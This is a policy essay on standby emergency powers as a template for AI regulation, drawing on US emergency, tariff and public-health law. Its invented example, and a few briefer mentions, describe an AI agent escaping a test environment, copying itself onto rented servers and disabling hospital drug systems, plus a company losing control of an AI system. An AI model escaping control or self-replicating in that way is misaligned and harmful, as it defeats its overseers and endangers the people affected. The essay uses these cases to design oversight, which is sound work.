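# Standby regulatory powers that activate only in a defined emergency, and their use as a model for AI law

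## What a standby power is and why some want one for AI

A standby power is a legal authority that a legislature grants in advance but officials may use only after someone has declared or found a defined emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) distinguishes US powers that a president can use at any time from those that "remain dormant" until the president formally declares a national emergency.

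Standby powers are nearly as old as the United States. In 1792, as resistance to a federal whiskey tax grew in western Pennsylvania and farther south, Congress authorized the president to call out the militia, but only after a public proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued one in August 1794, and when the uprising continued, he took command of the troops. In 1973, a Senate committee listed about 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, the great majority of them not in use. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 that a single presidential declaration would make available today.

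Several proposals would give governments standby powers over artificial intelligence. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill under which US homeland security officials could order firms to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Eleven British MPs have backed an amendment that would let ministers turn off data centers and AI systems in a national emergency, according to the news site TechRound. An earlier model bill, published in 2024 by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also contained emergency powers, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *RTFB*.

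### The parts of a standby power

A fictional statute, the AI Emergency Restrictions Act, shows how the parts of a standby power fit together. The country, officials and events in this example are also fictional.

A standby power begins with an enabling law, the statute that creates the power. The invented country's parliament passes its enabling law after ordinary hearings, in a year with no emergency.

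The act must then name a trigger, meaning the facts, finding or vote that the law requires before anyone can use the power. The trigger here is that an AI system is running on computers its developer does not control and has cut off electricity, water or hospital care for at least 10,000 people.

Someone has to formally state that the trigger has been met, and this statement is called the declaration. In the invented country, the infrastructure minister signs it, but only after the head of the national AI testing institute has confirmed both facts in writing. The signature activates the power, meaning that it can now be used, but no firm has to do anything yet.

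The declaration gives the minister two powers. The minister may issue a shutdown order, which is a government order to restrict, suspend or switch off an AI system, and may demand records from the developer and from the companies that rent computers to the developer. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a software company's test environment, copies itself to rented servers and jams the drug-dispensing systems of nine hospitals with 14,000 patients. The head of the institute signs on Tuesday morning, and the minister declares an emergency at noon. By three o'clock the minister has ordered the developer to suspend the model and two cloud companies to freeze their servers.

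The declaration lapses after 30 days unless parliament votes for another 30. The act also has a sunset clause, meaning the law itself expires five years after passage unless parliament renews it. If it expires, the government can no longer declare an emergency under it.

The last part is review by the legislature and the courts. Parliament can end the emergency early by a simple majority, and a firm under an order can challenge it before a judge within five days. One of the cloud companies challenges its order and shows that no copy of the agent ever reached its servers. The judge cancels that order and leaves the others in place. The hospitals recover, parliament lets the declaration run out, and the power is inactive again on the thirty-first day.

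In real statutes, some of these parts are usually weaker than others. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to declare an emergency formally and specify which powers the declaration will activate. But it gives the president broad discretion over what counts as an emergency, and its provisions for ending one have proved weak. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has found that presidents routinely do. In the act's first four decades, Congress voted once to end an emergency, which President Trump had declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the measure.

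A more basic difficulty is that the law needs a trigger, a rule that defines the emergency in advance. The Congressional Research Service describes an emergency as sudden, dangerous and of unknown duration, and cites the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin for the view that emergencies are too unstable and too rare to handle by rule. A narrow trigger may not cover the next crisis, but loosening it in effect lets the official who declares the emergency decide what counts as one.

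### Standing rules, shelved drafts and crisis laws

Besides standby powers, the most familiar way for a government to prepare for an AI emergency is a standing duty, which applies whether or not an emergency exists. China has relied on standing duties in its 2023 rules for public-facing generative AI, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reviews. Providers whose models could sway public opinion or mobilize people must register them and pass a security assessment before release. In the United States, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would displace three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It lists the functions at stake as transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

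An advantage of standing duties is that officials learn from them in ordinary years. Under a reporting rule, the institute in the invented country might have learned about the escaped agent before the agent reached a hospital. But a duty to report doesn't give officials authority to stop anything. In April 2026, a student complained in a column in The Progressive that California companies must report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days, but no government body has the power to act on the report.

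The second alternative is to draft a law in advance without passing it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, makes the fullest case for this, though it is mainly about treaties. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international agreement on AI close to impossible for now, but that a crisis may briefly make it possible. They want governments to have texts ready for that moment, which they call "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" arrangements. Their main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a worldwide agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A full US-led draft existed years before enough countries supported it, so agreement followed relatively fast once they did.

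Chatham House attaches conditions to this. Drafters must settle the core early: what the agreement covers, the main obligations and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. The rest should come in modules, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis they face. Existing bodies should be able to enforce the agreement. The approach appeals to governments because they can agree on wording without yet committing money, and can leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the burden, until the text enters into force.

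A shelved draft is limited because, as the paper concedes, its use still depends on political will at the time. In the invented country, the government would have had to summon parliament on Tuesday morning, with the hospitals already down, and win a vote. With a standby power, the legislature has already voted. Chatham House also recommends such powers, separately and for domestic use, in the form of contingency regimes with pre-defined triggers, authority to demand data and temporarily restrict operations, and scrutiny by the courts. The column in The Progressive likewise calls for both "prepared legislation on the shelf" and shutdown authority established in advance, as though they were one request. But the legislature would still have to pass the prepared legislation, and in a fast crisis there may not be time.

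The remaining option is to write the law during the crisis. Legislators then know what has gone wrong and have the public's attention and perhaps its consent, advantages they lack when drafting in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute new capital rules for banks to the 2008 financial crisis and international norms on nuclear safety to the Chernobyl disaster. They also warn that crises produce governance "of some kind" far more reliably than good governance, and that quality depends heavily on preparation beforehand.

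In an emergency, an executive may act before the law authorizes it. In April 1861, after seven southern states had seceded and while Congress was out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded their ports by proclamation. In May he enlarged the army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the authority to raise armies. He told Congress in July that he had acted on "a popular demand and a public necessity" and trusted it to ratify what he had done. Congress approved the enlargement of the forces. A standby power is partly meant to avoid that sequence by having the legislature set conditions before the executive acts.

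The categories overlap. The American kill-switch bill is a response to events, introduced days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test, but it is written to govern future emergencies. It would also impose a standing duty on developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

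### The case from uncertain timing

Informed people disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy and the balance of power, and much of the argument for a dormant AI law rests on that disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

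Six months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. This is a higher bar than the survey's with a much earlier date, so differing definitions do not explain the gap. The timing of the forecasts may explain some of it. Patel had shortened the estimate sharply over the preceding three months, and the survey's near-term forecasts were going out of date while it was still open. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability; on May 8, the evaluation group METR put one at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

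Experts still disagree, however, despite recent evidence. In a debate that Patel (2026) summarized in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Individual forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved more than a year earlier within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

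A legislature cannot settle this dispute. If it imposes strict standing rules now and the slow forecasts are right, firms will bear the cost for a generation before the danger arrives. If it waits and the fast forecasts are right, it will be writing law during the emergency. A power tied to facts instead of a date lets the legislature avoid this choice. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) reason similarly in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose nature and timing they do not know. They propose testing whether a threat is plausible, which is much easier to show than that it is likely.

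Some also want standby powers because they allow a faster response. Goitein severely criticizes how presidents have used emergency powers, but accepts the basic reason for having them, which is that Congress is a deliberative body of two chambers and cannot always respond fast enough. It is harder to say how much faster an AI crisis would move. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote for planners, a company under competitive pressure hands much of its research to an AI system that has already sped the work up tenfold. The company then loses control of the system while officials in Washington still rank the danger below others. The scenario is not evidence of how fast a real crisis would move, but it does suggest why a government might want to decide which department is in charge before a crisis begins.

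Standby powers also cost firms less. A firm pays for a standing duty with every model it releases, but pays very little for an idle power until somebody activates it. Where governments see AI as a source of growth and resist anything that slows it, this may be the most persuasive argument politically. It applies better to firms than to governments. The research institute LawAI, introducing an essay on what it calls radical optionality, says that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, and that society cannot wait until the technology is here to start building them. On that view, the people who would carry out the statute need to be at work from the beginning, even if the statute sits idle.

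### Capacity, legitimacy and three existing laws

An unused power may lose its capacity, meaning the staff, money, information, tools and tested plans that officials need to use it well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with a standing rule, a proposed requirement that the US government's AI testing center evaluate every frontier model before release. Developers could release on schedule even if the center had not finished, so the requirement would bind only as far as the center's staff and tools could keep up. An idle power is more exposed to this problem because years may pass without a case that reveals the staff have left. Definitions also need upkeep, and the institute observes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents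 that firms must report.

A standby power may also lose its legitimacy, which is the acceptance by the public, the legislature, the courts and the regulated firms that officials rightly hold and use it. After a law has gone unused for twenty years, few of the legislators who voted for it are still in office, and some of the firms it covers did not exist when it passed. Misuse of related emergency powers also damages legitimacy. Goitein counts nine national emergencies that President Trump declared in the first eight months of his second term, a record, and judges that almost all served to sideline Congress on matters of policy. That example gives legislators a reason to refuse a new emergency power over AI. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find current kill-switch proposals unclear about who would activate the switch, what it would shut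 off and when that would be justified, which gives skeptics another reason to refuse.

American law offers decades of experience with both difficulties, and three areas are the most useful. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government issue a rated order, a contract or order that a firm must put ahead of its other business. The act is a borderline case of a standby power because the Congressional Research Service classes it among the laws permanently available to a president, but some of its powers require a presidential finding first.

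Public-health emergency declarations are a more typical example of a standby power. The health secretary makes them under the Public Health Service Act, and they give health officials money and flexibility they otherwise lack. The Brennan Center lists the act as one of several emergency frameworks separate from the president's national emergencies.

In bank resolution, a public authority takes over a failing financial firm and sells it or winds it down in an orderly way. In the United States, that authority is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A finding about a single firm triggers the process, and the agency keeps staff and plans for takeovers even during long periods when hardly any banks fail.

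## Who declares an emergency, and on what facts

A legislature that writes a standby power must decide who can activate it and what facts they must find first. American statutes mainly require one official's finding, agreement among several bodies, or a measurable event, such as a number of deaths. A law can also combine these, as the invented AI Emergency Restrictions Act did by requiring both a count of the people affected and two signatures.

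### Three kinds of trigger

Emergency powers activate fastest when a single official can declare the emergency. A US president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and the health secretary can declare a public-health emergency alone. But the official who decides whether there is an emergency then also gains power by declaring one, which invites abuse. The official may also miss a real emergency because they disbelieve the first reports or don't want to admit that something has gone wrong.

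Emergency powers are harder to abuse when several bodies must agree to use them. For example, regulators must vote before the government can seize a large financial firm. Trade law has weaker checks, some of which Chief Justice John Roberts listed in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs. Before the president can restrict imports on national-security grounds, the commerce secretary must investigate, consult the defense secretary and report that the imports threaten security. Another tariff law calls for the International Trade Commission to investigate, hold public hearings and issue a report. The commerce secretary's investigation can take up to 270 days, which may be tolerable for steel imports but would be far too slow to stop an AI agent that is copying itself between servers.

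Requiring two agencies to agree before declaring an emergency reduces false alarms but causes them to miss more real emergencies. Suppose each agency recognizes 90 percent of real emergencies and wrongly sees an emergency in 10 percent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. If either agency can declare alone, they catch 99 percent of real emergencies but raise a false alarm in 19 percent of harmless cases. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 1 percent of harmless cases, but the agencies miss 19 percent of real emergencies. In practice, two agencies that read the same intelligence report will often make the same mistake, and requiring both to agree then adds delay but little protection.

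A trigger based on a measured event leaves the least room for argument, since it is easier to exaggerate a threat than a death toll. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on shutting down dangerous models, uses casualty and damage thresholds of this kind. But such thresholds are met only after harm has occurred, so the government cannot use the powers against a stolen model or an escaped agent that has not yet harmed anyone. Someone also has to certify the cause. If patients die in a storm during which a hospital's AI system also failed, officials could argue for months about what caused the deaths.

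Many statutes describe the triggering event in words, without a numerical threshold, so officials can stretch the definition. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out an invasion or "predatory incursion". Goitein notes that presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars before President Trump invoked it to deport 137 Venezuelans. He argued that a criminal gang had invaded the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government, despite what Goitein calls a wealth of contradictory evidence.

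Still, even a loose description of an emergency lets a judge check whether the facts fit it. Trump also sent National Guard troops to Portland, Oregon, under a statute that applies when the president cannot execute the laws with regular forces. Immigration officers there had kept working throughout the protests, and a federal judge blocked the deployment in October 2025.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

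The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets one official, the President, declare an emergency, and it does not define the term. Congress passed it because earlier emergencies had stayed in effect after their causes had passed. By the early 1970s, as Becky Little recounts for the History channel, the bombing of Cambodia, the Watergate scandal and the FBI's covert operations against political groups had led Congress to reexamine executive power. The Senate committee that counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973 also found four emergencies still in effect. Harry Truman had declared one and Richard Nixon two. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in 1933 over the banks, so the country had legally been in a state of emergency for forty years.

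The *National Emergencies Act* ended the powers that officials held under those old declarations, after a two-year delay. The president can declare a new emergency without anyone else's agreement. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, explains that the act requires the president to send a proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

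Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order*, no official may exercise any emergency power until the president has named the statutes that the government intends to use. This constrains the government by letting Congress, the courts and the affected firms see which laws it is relying on. The president can still add statutes in later orders. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and was still expanding it on April 20, 2026, with five determinations that day, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

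The president can renew a declaration for another year just by publishing a notice, without new evidence or a vote. In a typical notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026), the president extended the emergencies over the border and drug cartels together. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The oldest emergency still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979.

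Automatic expiry does have some effect. The Brennan Center found no sign that anyone continued or formally ended the 2009 swine flu emergency or a 2020 emergency over the security of the electric grid, so both would have expired under the one-year rule. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued its renewal late. But a president who still wants the power can declare another emergency. In August 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced a new one over the electric grid.

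Congress was supposed to be the other check. The act provides for a review every six months, and its text suggests that Congress must vote each time. In practice, both chambers have treated the vote as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, a guide to the procedure. No vote takes place unless a member introduces a resolution to end the emergency, which a committee then has 15 days to report.

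### How Congress lost its veto

The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers by simple majority and does not need the president's signature. This was a form of legislative veto, a device Congress had put into many statutes so that it could delegate powers and still overturn particular uses of them.

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had suspended his deportation on grounds of hardship. The House of Representatives then overruled them by resolution, as immigration law allowed either chamber to do. The Court held that a vote that changes a person's legal rights is an act of lawmaking, so under the Constitution both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it.

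The case concerned a resolution that one chamber passed about a few immigrants, but the court's reasoning also covered resolutions passed by both chambers, because those did not go to the president either. In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto like any bill.

That raised the number of votes needed to end an emergency over the president's objection. With every member voting, it had once taken 218 representatives and 51 senators. It now takes 290 and 67, the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Opponents of the 2019 border-wall emergency won majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, the Cato Institute reports. Those majorities would have been enough under the original act, but they were 38 votes short of two-thirds in the House and seven short in the Senate.

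Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center's list by resolution, the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, and that resolution became law because President Biden signed it. So this check works when the president agrees or when opposition is overwhelming, but usually neither is true in the cases that most need a check. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Ilya Somin (2026) describes several US emergency powers as potentially dangerous and badly in need of reform. Somin writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and Goitein for the liberal Brennan Center, so the complaint comes from more than one side of politics.

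A legislature can guard against this problem by making a power end unless lawmakers vote to keep it. The law that lets a president take control of the police in Washington, D.C., ends that control after 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached in 2025, Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act. Goitein points out that none of the 137 provisions that a declaration makes available gives a president authority over that police force. Congress did not extend his control, and it lapsed.

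### Counting the emergencies

Goitein gave the figure of 137 provisions in October 2025. The Brennan Center counted 123 in 2019, plus 13 that become available only when Congress declares the emergency. The number of emergencies in force has grown faster. There were 30 on February 1, 2019, according to a Congressional Research Service tabulation cited in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood 2019). By June 24, 2026, the Brennan Center had listed 91 declarations since 1979, of which roughly 50 were still in force. That list predates the August emergency over the electric grid.

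Most of these emergencies are sanctions programs against foreign governments, companies or individuals, so the totals do not mean that the country faces fifty crises. Presidents have used this procedure for sanctions for decades. Goitein counts only five declarations of any other kind before 2019, all responses to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Judging by the totals, both branches have become used to emergencies as an ordinary way to run foreign policy, and that habit made the next step easier.

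### Tariffs by emergency declaration

The sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which has a narrower trigger. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and must declare a national emergency over it.

IEEPA then allows the president to take certain actions toward property in which a foreign country or citizen has any interest. The statute lists these actions in nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate", "nullify" and "prohibit", and applies them to transactions such as "importation". The government's case for tariffs depended on "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute.

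No president had used IEEPA for a tariff before 2025. On February 1 of that year, Trump announced duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, citing emergencies largely over illegal drugs. On April 2 he declared another emergency, this one over the trade deficit, and announced duties of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every trading partner. Within about a week he had raised the new duty on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent and then, a day later, to 125 percent.

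Two small businesses sued in one court, and five others, joined by twelve states, sued in another. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority read the text the same way. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, for instance, but the government conceded that the agency cannot tax it.

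None of the actions named by the other eight verbs raises revenue either. Because IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, the government's reading would also have allowed taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The government replied that a president who may ban imports must be able to do something milder. The Court answered that a tariff differs from a ban in kind as well as in severity.

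### How the justices divided

The six justices disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it. He noted that officials expected the tariffs to cut federal deficits by $4 trillion. The largest sum in the Court's earlier major questions cases was $430 billion, the student debt that the Biden administration had tried to cancel under a different emergency law.

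The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress writes them broadly because nobody can foresee what a crisis will require. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning in a 1952 opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". On the government's reading, he wrote, a declaration that no court could review would allow unlimited tariffs, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop them. Congress would need that majority because of *Chadha*, and Roberts treated this as a reason to read the statute narrowly.

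Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, with Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a familiar way to regulate imports. He also argued that an appeals court had in 1975 read the same phrase in an older law to permit President Nixon's import surcharge, and that Congress reused the phrase two years later. In his view, the major questions doctrine should not apply to a statute about foreign affairs.

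Only two other justices, Gorsuch and Barrett, joined Roberts's passages on the doctrine, so those passages do not bind lower courts. The two also disagree about what the doctrine is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress, since a power once given away "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Barrett sees it as a way of finding the most natural meaning of a text in its context.

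The votes look different for a domestic emergency law, so the even split may not mean that the doctrine is weak. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have joined major-questions decisions against domestic agencies, and the foreign-affairs exception that Kavanaugh wanted would not help an official regulating American firms at home. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might be more receptive to such an official. Gorsuch complained that members of that group had read broad words generously when agencies wanted to cancel student debt or halt evictions during the pandemic, but had read IEEPA strictly. An official who stretched an old domestic statute to cover AI could therefore still face six skeptical justices, with Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito in place of Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson.

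The official's legal difficulty would depend on the statute's wording. Goitein lists a power to shut down or take over communications facilities among those that a declaration can unlock. A government might argue that a data center running a chatbot is such a facility. That argument would be stronger than the case for tariffs in that the statute does mention shutting things down, and a shutdown order is not a tax. Roberts pressed the doctrine hardest because taxation belongs to Congress. But the argument would also have weaknesses, because no president has used the law that way and the economic stakes would be very large. Congress could avoid the dispute by passing a new statute that names AI systems and shutdown orders.

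The justices decided what IEEPA allows once there is an emergency, but not whether a long-standing trade deficit is one. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency in March 2026, a month after losing the case. The Congressional Research Service reports that he also kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty-free treatment of small parcels.

The president based new tariffs on a 1974 law that expressly permits them, up to 15 percent and for up to 150 days. The law applies when the country has a "large and serious" deficit in its balance of payments, which measures payments to and from the rest of the world. The government's own lawyers had earlier told a court that the law had no obvious application to trade deficits. It remains uncertain how closely judges would examine the president's claim that the facts meet the law's condition. Even when an official stretches such a condition, strict limits on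 amount and duration, like those Congress wrote into the 1974 law, still apply.

### How sure the official should be

Whoever holds the trigger has to decide before the facts are certain. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. An official who acts faces an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and one who does nothing faces an expected loss of *pL*. Acting is the better choice when

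*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that in the invented country, suspending the AI model by mistake would cost its users $200 million, and leaving a real attack alone would cost $1.8 billion more than stopping it. The threshold is then 200 / (200 + 1,800), or 10 percent. If the minister thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the attack is real, she should act.

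A minister who acts on such warnings will usually turn out to be wrong. Over a hundred warnings, always acting would mean 85 false alarms costing $17 billion in total, while never acting would mean 15 disasters costing $27 billion. Acting is $10 billion cheaper, but the public will see 85 shutdowns that proved unnecessary. If people or firms stop complying after the first few, later orders will prevent less harm, and acting will save less than $10 billion.

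The rule can help in drafting because *C* depends on which powers a declaration unlocks. If a demand for records costs a firm $2 million and might avert $198 million in harm, the demand is worth making at a probability of only 1 percent. Congress could therefore set a low bar for demanding information and a higher one for shutting a system down. A time limit also lowers *C*, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

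The same arithmetic shows the drawback of waiting for a measured event. By the time the death toll reaches the number in the statute, *p* is close to 1, but some of the loss has already happened. If half of the $1.8 billion is gone by then, even a perfectly accurate declaration can save only the other half.

*L* should also count only the harm that the order would prevent. If copies of the agent are running in other countries and a domestic shutdown would stop only a quarter of the damage, *L* falls to $450 million and the threshold rises to about 31 percent. The official may also be able to wait an hour and learn more, which the formula ignores. If waiting would do little harm and a test result is due soon, it can be better to hold off even above the threshold.

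For AI, the more serious difficulty is that nobody knows *L*. Suppose a false alarm would cost $10 billion and a real emergency anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion. The threshold then lies somewhere between 91 percent and 1 percent, a range too wide to guide a decision. Averaging over the possibilities gives a single threshold, but it is sensitive to small changes in the assumed probabilities. With a 1 percent chance of the trillion-dollar case and a 99 percent chance of the billion-dollar one, the threshold is 48 percent. If the chance of the worst case is 2 percent, it is 32 percent. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether that chance is 1 percent or 2 percent. An official who includes human extinction in *L* can justify acting on almost any warning, and people then argue about the size of the imagined catastrophe instead of the evidence.

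The rule also assumes that the person deciding bears the consequences, or at least weighs them as the public would. Suppose the minister feels only a tenth of the cost of a false alarm, because it falls on software firms and their customers, but would take the full blame for a disaster. The minister would then declare an emergency when its probability reached about 1 percent, while the public's threshold is 10 percent. Now suppose a needless shutdown would end the minister's career, but inaction would be easy to excuse, so the minister feels only a tenth of the harm it causes. The minister's threshold then rises to about 53 percent, and real emergencies go undeclared.

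An official who gains from the declaration itself may declare an emergency even when *p* is zero. Trump said of the border-wall emergency, "I didn't need to do this", and added that he wanted to build the wall faster. Importers paid the tariffs to the Treasury whether or not the emergencies were real. A second body that doesn't share in the gain can correct for this, but with the delay and missed emergencies described above. Another remedy is to make the government compensate firms for false alarms. Kavanaugh warned in his dissent that the United States might have to refund billions of dollars to importers. But taxpayers would pay for the refunds, not the official who made the declaration.

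## What a public-health declaration unlocks and how it ends

A president can activate powers under many statutes with one declaration, but American public-health law divides its emergency powers among several declarations, each with its own trigger and way of ending. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most of them were active at once, and they looked to the public like one emergency.

### Four separate switches

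Four of these powers matter most. *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, a guide from the preparedness office (ASPR) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains how they relate to one another.

| Power | What officials must find or declare | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 emergency | A disease or other event presents a public-health emergency | Grants, contracts, temporary hiring, extra time for reports | After 90 days without a renewal, or earlier if the secretary ends it |
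| Section 1135 waiver | A section 319 emergency and a presidential emergency or disaster declaration | Exceptions to Medicare, Medicaid and health-privacy rules | With the emergency, or after 60 days without a renewal |
| Emergency use authorization | An actual or potential emergency of a listed kind that justifies emergency use | Use of unapproved drugs, tests and devices | When the secretary terminates the declaration or regulators revoke the authorization |
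| PREP Act declaration | A public-health emergency, or a credible risk of one | Immunity from most lawsuits over drugs, vaccines and tests | On a date the secretary chooses |

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act is the best known of the four, but by itself it doesn't unlock much. The health secretary consults public-health officials as necessary and must notify Congress within 48 hours, according to ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*. The secretary can act without a governor's request and before a hurricane reaches land. The declaration mainly helps the government spend money and move staff. For example, HHS can hire temporary workers without the usual competition and can let a governor reassign state health workers whose salaries come from federal grants. The declaration cannot override state rules on who may practice medicine. It also lets HHS use an emergency fund,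 if Congress has put money in it. The fund held about $57,000 when the opioid emergency began in 2017.

Most section 319 emergencies are local and short. Storms, floods and wildfires account for most of the new declarations on ASPR's list since 2017, and many of those lapsed after a single term. In October 2026, HHS (2026) announced emergencies in Florida and Alabama after Hurricane Isaias.

Waivers under section 1135 of the Social Security Act require emergency declarations by both the health secretary and the president to be in effect. A waiver can allow Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to pay for treatment by a doctor licensed in another state. Hospitals usually have to request waivers, and officials decide case by case. Because the waivers depend on the secretary's declaration under section 319, they end when that emergency ends.

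Emergency use authorization does not depend on section 319. First, the secretary of homeland security, defense or health makes a finding about the threat, depending on what kind it is. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then authorize particular products, each of which must pass four tests, according to an FDA presentation: the disease must be serious or life-threatening, there must be reason to believe that the product "may be effective", its benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative available. The emergency need not be an epidemic. In August 2026, according to the Federal Register, the health secretary used this power for drugs to treat pain in wounded soldiers.

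The fourth power comes from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act. It protects companies that make and distribute medical products, and people who administer them, from lawsuits over injuries. The only exception is for death or serious injury from "willful misconduct", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2*. An injured patient can instead apply to a federal compensation program, which requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. The law therefore encourages firms to move quickly by shifting much of the cost of mistakes onto the people they injure.

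Separating the powers lets officials match each one to the need. If a test is still useful after hospitals have recovered, the FDA can leave it on the market while the waivers end. But it also means officials may announce that the emergency is over when only one declaration has ended and two others remain in effect.

### Covid-19 and the protections that outlasted it

Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a section 319 emergency over Covid-19 on January 31, 2020, retroactive to January 27. Azar and his successor renewed it 13 times, and it ended on May 11, 2023. Congress had ended the separate national emergency a month earlier.

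The Covid-19 public health emergency became hard to end for reasons that had little to do with the virus. Leonard and Alexander (2023) reported for Politico, in *The End of the Covid-19 Public Health Emergency*, that hundreds of regulations depended on the declaration. Under one, Medicare officials let hospitals treat more patients at home. In March 2020, Congress had also offered states extra money for Medicaid, the insurance program for people with low incomes, if they kept patients enrolled until the emergency ended, so ending it would have put millions of people's coverage in doubt. President Biden said in September 2022 that the pandemic was over, but the health secretary renewed the emergency the next month and twice more after that. Congress cut the link to Medicaid enrollment in December 2022, which removed one of the strongest reasons to keep renewing the emergency.

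When the emergency ended, HHS (2023) told the public that emergency use authorizations would continue. They could continue because an authorization depends on its own declaration, as FDA's *FAQs* explains. HHS had also changed the legal basis in advance. On March 15, 2023, it amended the underlying finding to also cover a "significant potential" for an emergency. On May 9, two days before the section 319 emergency ended, it amended the PREP Act declaration to cite a credible risk of a future emergency.

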